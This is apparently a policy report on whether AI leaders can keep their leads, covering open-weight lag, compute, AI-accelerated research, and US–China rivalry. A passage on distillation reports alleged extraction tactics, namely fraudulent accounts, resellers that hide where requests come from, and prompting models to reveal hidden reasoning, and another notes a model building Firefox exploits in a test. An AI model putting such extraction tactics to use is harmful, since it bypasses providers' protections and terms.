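The choice of first inventor is often arbitrary. For the magnetron, one could choose Samuel in 1934, the Leningrad engineers in 1936 and 1937, Nakajima in 1939 or Randall and Boot in 1940. For the jet engine, one could choose Whittle, who had the earlier patent, or von Ohain, whose engine flew first. The choice can also determine whether the inventor seems to have won control. The inventor of EUV lithography lost out if that means whoever first projected a pattern with the light, but has a monopoly if it means whoever first built a machine that a chip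 factory could use. Dating an invention later makes it more likely that the inventor and the producer are the same.

The cases are also not independent. The bomb, radar and the jet all passed from Britain to the United States between 1940 and 1941, under the same wartime pressures, so they are closer to one case than to three. The two semiconductor cases are connected too, since American officials kept Nikon out of the EUV consortium partly because of what Japan had done to the American chip industry.

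Five cases would be too few to tell the four explanations apart even if the cases were independent. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. In lithography, tacit knowledge, a bottleneck and political choice all favor ASML, and no other case shows what would have happened without one of them.

### The nuclear analogy

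Researchers who write about AI use the atomic bomb more often than the other cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is software, is developed by private companies and has uses throughout the economy. Hatz's main finding is that many of the works make arguments that do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike.

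Some writers on AI borrow concepts from nuclear history. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which no state dares to seek dominance because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. Other writers look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one reading because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Still others cite the proposals of the 1940s as evidence that governments can take radical ideas seriously.

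Several proposals would control AI chips much as governments control fissile material, but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Somebody can also release a trained model for others to run, which has no direct nuclear parallel, so a government could lose control of a finished model even if it controlled every chip factory.

Hatz does not list predicting who will control AI among the main uses of the nuclear analogy. Some of the writers reviewed admit that history offers no counterfactuals and that the nuclear age is a sample of one. Hatz still considers the analogy clearly useful to scholars, but the selection of works may have contributed to that conclusion. The review excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so it was unlikely to include anyone who had concluded that nuclear history has nothing to teach.

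### Races with only one runner

The United States also built the atomic bomb first against rivals that had barely mobilized. Many of the physicists who urged it to build a bomb feared that Germany would have one first. But in 1942 German leaders decided against a large bomb project, which they expected to take three or four years. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb project to beat, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. The American success therefore does not show how large an effort the United States would have needed against a determined competitor.

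American officials made a similar mistake about missiles. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the first fully successful American test. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had four, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet Union had learned to make the weapon first, but its leaders had decided not to build many of the early models, though they boasted in public that they were doing so.

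Some people who work on the risks of AI conclude that a government should find out whether a rival is racing before it starts a crash program. That is sound advice, though hard to follow. In 1941 neither Britain nor the United States had a clear view of the German project. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. After the war, one American estimate was that the Soviet Union would need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

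## AI companies: how long research leads last and what computing power buys

Google researchers invented the design behind almost every leading AI model and published it in 2017. Five years later, a much smaller company, OpenAI, used it to build the first mass-market product. Since then, competitors have matched most research leads within months, although the leading companies now keep more of their work secret.

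### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer. Earlier language models read text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so a company can split the work among thousands of processors and train a much larger model in the same time.

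Google patented the transformer but did not use the patent to stop competitors. OpenAI released its first transformer model, GPT, a year after Google's paper introducing the design, and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced a similar chatbot in 2021 but did not open one to the public until four months after ChatGPT.

Teece's theory does not explain this well. Copying was easy, so the theory implies that control should have gone to Google, which owned the complementary assets. Google had data centers, its own AI chips and more than a billion users, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Horowitz's account of the Royal Navy and the aircraft carrier fits better, because Google made most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that sometimes invented facts was a risk to a product that already worked.

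Google's assets helped it recover. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, against 169 for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At the recent pace of about two points a month, Google was about six weeks behind. The gap may be noise, because Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model can span ten points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by 11 November Anthropic had a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 174. That single release widened Anthropic's lead over Gemini 4 Argon from three points to eight.

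### From o1 to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's next big lead was shorter. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The company hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the leading models at its release, exactly the time since o1's preview.

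OpenAI kept o1's method secret but published a chart showing that the model's accuracy rose the longer it worked on a problem. Competitors learned from this that the approach worked and was worth paying for, much as the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was feasible. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would also have saved DeepSeek time.

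In October 2026 two companies reached the same important result almost together, so neither had much of a lead. Both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal version of its Claude model had found the core algorithm without human help on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published, so Anthropic could not have copied the idea from the announcement. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

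This one coincidence suggests that when competitors apply similar models to the same famous problems, a discovery may stay exclusive for less than a month. It does not prove that the two companies are equally capable in general.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a company releases a model's weights, nobody can control who uses the model. The time open-weight models take to match the leading companies' models is therefore a rough measure of how long those companies can keep a given level of capability to themselves.

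Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as well and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model, it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag therefore depends on when it is measured, because it grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

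The measured lead also depends on the test. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, counting from GPT-4o's release to Llama's in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that open-weight models didn't catch up with GPT-4o until December 2024, seven months after its release.

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind the leading models on tests that developers have had less chance to prepare for. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's previous estimate. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the October lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on the cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between OpenAI's leading models of March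 and April. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The lag for practical work is therefore probably closer to six months than to three.

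Even a model six months behind the leading one can be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A company with a six-month lead can control access to a new capability for only about six months.

The lag has not shrunk steadily, although some people expected it to. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line and forecast that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

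### What a three-month lag is worth

A great deal can change in three months if progress is fast enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

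If the follower is on the same path as the leader but some months behind, then

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A follower three months behind would manage about 20 hours at the slower doubling rate and 15 hours at the faster one. When progress speeds up, a company's advantage can therefore grow even if its competitors are no further behind in time.

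This example is only illustrative, because the three-month lag comes from an index of general test scores, while the doubling time comes from METR's software tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) takes both figures from METR's data. It finds a lag of 4.4 months and a ratio of 1.74, using a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models.

Equal ratios of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Benchmarks may also greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI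 and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If every company's models fall short by a similar factor, the ratio between leader and follower would stay the same, but both could do much less than the benchmark implies.

### Whether compute or ideas drive progress

Compute, the processing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with models, is AI's closest equivalent to factories. If compute decides who leads, the company with the most chips should have the best model.

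Better methods have also mattered a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that Z.ai used about a fifth as many to train GLM-4.7, released in December 2025. Yet GLM-4.7 scored 145 on the capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

But some of the best ideas work only with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. From other studies, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design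 grows with the amount of compute. A laboratory with few chips would therefore have seen little benefit from the most important idea of the period. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because it was estimated by extending results from small models to much larger ones.

Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development. Only a minority of the research compute went into the final training of released models. A follower that knows which experiments worked can skip many of the others, which helps explain how Chinese companies stay within months of the leaders with far fewer chips.

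Nobody knows how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from four leading AI developers. In the first, researchers and compute were easy to substitute for each other. In the second, where they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the two were hardly substitutable. The data covered so few companies and years that the result depended mainly on whether they made this assumption.

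### Companies with more chips than success

Elon Musk's company xAI is the best evidence that compute is not enough. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. OpenAI used about an eighth as many for GPT-5, which was released a month later and scored 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.4. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, and the scores' margins of error overlap. GPT-5 may therefore not have been better, but xAI gained no visible advantage from using nearly eight times the compute. In December 2025 DeepSeek came within a point of Grok 4's score with less than a hundredth of the compute, though it had nearly five more months to learn from others.

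By 2026 xAI was renting compute to Anthropic, according to the policy researcher Anton Leicht in *The Moonshot*. Teece would call a data center full of standard AI chips a generic asset, because it can train other companies' models as well as its owner's. An AI company with good methods and paying customers can rent one, whereas EMI could not rent General Electric's hospital sales and service network. The owner still has some power, since it can raise the price or decline to renew the contract.

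Meta also has very large data centers, and Leicht describes its AI laboratory as troubled by internal conflict. Yet in April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, less than three points behind the best public model at the time. Plentiful computing power may help a company stay close to the leader more than it helps the company take the lead.

Leicht warns that the few million dollars often quoted for the final training run of a Chinese model are misleading, because a company at the frontier also needs compute for experiments, for increasingly expensive stages of training and for running the AI agents that help its researchers. The amount needed to keep up is rising quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

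Most companies can pay for that growth only if they have customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. Customers also provide training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Developers of downloadable models see much less of that feedback because other people run the models.

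### Unreleased models

The measured lags are between public models, and a company may have a better one it has not released. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a competitor that seems three months behind is actually six months behind, unless the competitor is also holding something back. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon only two weeks before everyone else, but outsiders cannot tell how long Google had already used it internally.

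An AI company that keeps its best model private gives up revenue it could spend on computing power. If it sells access, competitors' engineers get a better tool for their own work, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using their models to build rivals. A company can therefore extend its lead by withholding its best model only as long as it can afford to forgo the sales.

### AI that speeds up AI research

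A lead could also last if the leader's AI made its research faster than anyone else's. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 to find out whether this was happening. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on internal models, staffing and compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

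The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in released models alone.

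Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July.

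If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a simple identity:

capability = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms.

The growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

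Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute is fixed, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore implies a four- to ninefold increase in labor. She raises this estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to her figure, but people are poor judges of such speed-ups. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

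This argument depends heavily on the square root, which implies that enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's second model it cannot. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strictest view, that more labor achieves little unless compute also grows faster. But he thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later, especially if the best algorithms appear only at larger scales.

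None of this gives Anthropic a growing lead if its competitors are speeding up as well, and at least one, OpenAI, seems to be. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

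The open-weight lag provides another rough test. Suppose Anthropic doubled its pace in October 2025, while open-weight developers were three months behind and kept to the old pace. After a year, Anthropic would have made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the others 12. The others would then be where Anthropic had been after four and a half months, so the lag would have grown from three months to seven and a half. Raschka's figure in December was three months and Epoch AI's average for 2026 was four, so either the open-weight developers sped up too or much of Anthropic's gain is in models it has not released. The lag in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, is closer to what would be expected if only Anthropic had sped up.

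METR may know which of these is right, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to make redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that competitors could use some of what it knows just by reading about it. That part of its lead depends on secrecy, as OpenAI's lead with o1 did for 130 days.

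## The United States, China and smaller countries

The United States has the best AI models and about five times as much computing power as China. China employs more of the top AI researchers, generates more than twice as much electricity and has five times as many factory robots. In 1941 Britain had the better science and the United States the greater industry, but today the United States and China each have some scientific and some industrial advantages.

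### Who leads in science

American companies lead in AI models. In early December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one. DeepSeek gave a similar estimate of the lag, "approximately three to six months", in the technical report on its V4 model, as quoted by Lawfare. A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth.

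China leads the United States in top AI researchers, scientific papers and AI patents. According to *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones. Chinese researchers wrote more than 35% of the papers in top-tier scientific journals in 2022, a larger share than the United States or the European Union. China also received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents in 2024 and 2025, though patents vary enormously in value. CFR adds that if the trend of the past ten years continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028, which would be a very sudden change from 37% against 32%.

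These measures disagree partly because countries can lead in different ways. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, analyzed tens of millions of papers published since 1990. They identified emerging areas, where separate ideas are converging and the number of papers is growing fast, and measured which countries' scientists work closest to the center of each. They also looked for surprising papers, which combined ideas in a way that was very unlikely at the time but later became routine. Chinese scientists appear in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with four times as many people in each. But a given American or European paper is more likely to be surprising, especially if surprise is defined as drawing on disciplines that are rarely combined.

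A country that is good at spotting a promising direction and putting many people to work on it should be able to follow a breakthrough quickly, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. But the data stop in 2023 and cover only published science, while the leading AI companies now keep much of their best work secret. Lockhart and colleagues also acknowledge that an odd idea from a famous university is more likely to start a trend, so the measure may partly reflect prestige.

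### Who leads in industry

National statistics are published late, so the latest comparisons of industrial capacity mostly cover 2023 to 2025. The figures below come from CFR, CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* and the economists Guo and Xu's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026).

| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing power, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Guo and Xu |
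| Share of world cloud market, three largest providers, mid-2025 | 63% | 8% | Guo and Xu |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | CFR |
| Share of world electricity, 2023 | under 16% | 31.7% | CSIS |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | CSIS |

By common estimates, China also accounts for close to 30% of the world's manufacturing by value, and the United States for about 17%.

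China leads in general industrial capacity but trails badly in compute, because it cannot make or buy enough advanced chips. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model considerably. DeepSeek uses the Huawei chips only to run the finished model. Extra power stations will do little for China's AI companies until the country has more advanced chips.

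American companies, by contrast, can buy the chips but struggle to find enough electricity and construction workers for their data centers, and some state governments have begun to resist new ones. CSIS notes that China has recently started building more nuclear power plants than the rest of the world combined, though this doesn't show how quickly it finishes them. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive chips, China could probably put them to use faster than the United States could.

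Two of the comparisons in the table are less lopsided than they look. The investment figures leave out government money, and CFR cites an estimate that the Chinese state spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The robot totals don't account for China's much larger workforce. CSIS's population figures imply about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people in China and 1.8 in the United States, so Chinese industry is only slightly more automated per person. The total number of robots matters more, though, for making something in large quantities.

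Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than compute alone would predict. If each country's compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, as the industry's quarterly additions have, a country with a fifth as much compute as another would need about 21 months to reach the other's present level (log 5 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.76 years). The gap is smaller partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and partly because Chinese developers can learn from what the Americans have already done.

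### How knowledge crosses the border

AI labs learn from each other most easily by reading published research. Google published the transformer, and DeepSeek published its method for training R1. Open weights also spread knowledge, mostly from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

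Hiring also spreads tacit knowledge. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht calls the recruitment of people from leading laboratories "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because recruits bring their former employers' techniques with them. He expects it to work less well in future, because the laboratories are dividing staff into groups that know less about one another's work. Many members of the leading American teams are Chinese, so China has more people to recruit than most countries. Some transfers are plainly illegal. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

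Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, falls somewhere in between. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical example. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers. They translated these with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained a version of Qwen on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

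Distillation is legal in itself, though it can break the American companies' terms of use. A distilled model does not gain all of the stronger model's abilities, and its developer still needs compute to train it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### The American accusation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, starting in mid-2025, to build its Kimi models. They also allege that Z.ai had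 extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

According to the agencies, Chinese developers opened fraudulent accounts and used resellers that hide where requests come from. The developers also asked models to explain the reasoning behind their answers, which the American companies try to keep hidden. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models, and said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

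China rejected all of this. The foreign ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry called the charges groundless, but it mostly argued that distillation is common practice. Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July, telling American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft but making no firm commitment.

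The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each account favors the side that gave it.

The documents AsiaOne describes show that distillation is common in China, but they cannot show how good Chinese models would be without it. Open-weight models' longer lag on private tests may come from distilling answers to familiar kinds of questions, but could equally come from training on the public tests. Distillation also does not explain how DeepSeek designed and trained very large models with relatively few chips, which takes engineering skill.

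A better test would come if the American companies managed to block distillation. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, the gap should then widen, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios predicted in April. The agencies suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. The Next Web points out that this would also harm ordinary customers suspected by mistake.

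### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, along with 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Exporting a large model's core technology would require a license if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the ten most capable in the world (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). The draft would also ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data.

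Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that companies have already released openly or described in academic papers is exempt. The open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would therefore be exempt despite exceeding 2 trillion parameters, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not.

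The controls would mainly affect companies that move or sell their technology abroad. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government ordered both companies to undo the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

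Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) described the revision of China's technology export rules as a way to "protect core technologies". A government has little reason to restrict exports of something that everyone else already has, so the draft suggests that China now believes it has leads to protect. The thresholds for AI models are fairly low, though. xAI used roughly five times as many operations as the threshold to train Grok 4 in 2025, and a model can rank tenth in the world without leading in anything. China's lead in solar power is much clearer. The commerce ministry also said the revision was meant to prevent misuse, citing AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

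### Using AI or leading it

Ding's history of general-purpose technologies suggests that a country can gain more by using AI widely than by having the best model. There is some evidence that a country can do one without the other. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, CFR reports. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in building models, had some of the highest rates, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth.

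Surveys disagree about whether China or the United States uses AI more. The three that CSIS compares found:

| Survey | What it counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organizations using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

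An organization counts as a user even if only a few of its employees have tried a chatbot. In the SAS survey, American organizations were slightly ahead of Chinese ones in fully building AI into their work. Microsoft's figures show that a much larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China, but they imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones.

American models are far more popular abroad than Chinese ones, at least as measured by website visits. RAND, an American research organization, found that American sites received 93% of visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. Early that year, DeepSeek's R1 had lifted the Chinese share to 13% within two months, but the share then settled at around 6%. These figures understate Chinese influence because they do not count companies that download a Chinese model and run it themselves.

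Guo and Xu doubt that China will benefit much from AI. They argue that industrial revolutions need strong consumer demand and free institutions, and that none has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. High wages give American companies a good reason to automate, while China suffers from weak demand and falling prices. The point about demand is plausible, but Chinese factories have installed two million robots despite weak demand. The historical claim is weaker, because few people in Britain could vote in 1780 and Germany came to dominate the chemical industry under an emperor.

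Leicht responds to the argument for adoption that nobody can adopt a model they are not allowed to use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). In *The Moonshot*, Leicht describes America's allies as collateral damage of a decision about domestic cybersecurity. He argues that if the best models decide economic and military power, a country without one is at the mercy of those that have one.

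He also thinks that staying a few months behind the leaders would not help. If the United States locks away its best models, followers cannot distill them or even see what they can do, and the leaders use AI agents to speed up their research further. If access stays open, a country can buy the best model and does not need a follower of its own. This leaves out a middle case, in which a country can usually buy the best model but wants a fallback during an interruption like the one in June.

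Much therefore depends on whether access is reliable. An American factory in 1900 owned its machine tools, and no foreign government could switch them off. A company that uses AI over the internet can lose access if the provider or the provider's government revokes permission. Ding's cases offer little guidance on a technology that the seller can withdraw after the buyer has reorganized around it.

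### What Britain kept of DeepMind

Britain had one of the world's best AI laboratories before most governments took much interest in AI. Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, for a reported £400 million in January 2014. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. The laboratory is still in London, and *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls it the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States.

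DeepMind's location in Britain gives the country very little control over it. Google decides what DeepMind works on, owns the models and the chips that run them, and sets the prices and conditions. The British government cannot keep anyone from using or copying the technology, whereas the American government can tell an American company to cut off foreigners. Since January 2022 British ministers have had broad powers to block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but Google had already bought DeepMind by then.

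Britain kept the people, their taxes and their tacit knowledge. Some of these people may start new companies there. Britain also gained prestige when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, much as it had when Hounsfield won a Nobel Prize for the EMI scanner.

A commenter on an essay by the research organization Forethought suggested that Britain could take over DeepMind, since it is still a British-registered company. But the staff could leave, and Google could withhold the chips, money and models it depends on. Similarly, Britain nationalized Power Jets but did not gain control of the jet industry.

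Blocking the sale in 2014 might not have kept Britain at the frontier either, because no British company could have given DeepMind as much computing power as Google did. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere stayed independent, but *The Moonshot* judges that neither has come close to the leading models. Britain probably had to choose between owning a much weaker laboratory and hosting a strong one that somebody else controlled. Without enough compute, an independent DeepMind would probably have become "a dwindling asset", as Anderson called British atomic research in 1942.

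### What smaller countries could do

Forethought recommends that middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries trade what the United States needs for guaranteed access to its best AI. They control several bottleneck inputs besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Japan, for example, produces about 90% of the light-sensitive films and certain high-performance plastics that chip factories use. Forethought says these countries should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also make cutting them off more damaging to the United States by hosting data centers, using AI widely and buying shares in AI companies.

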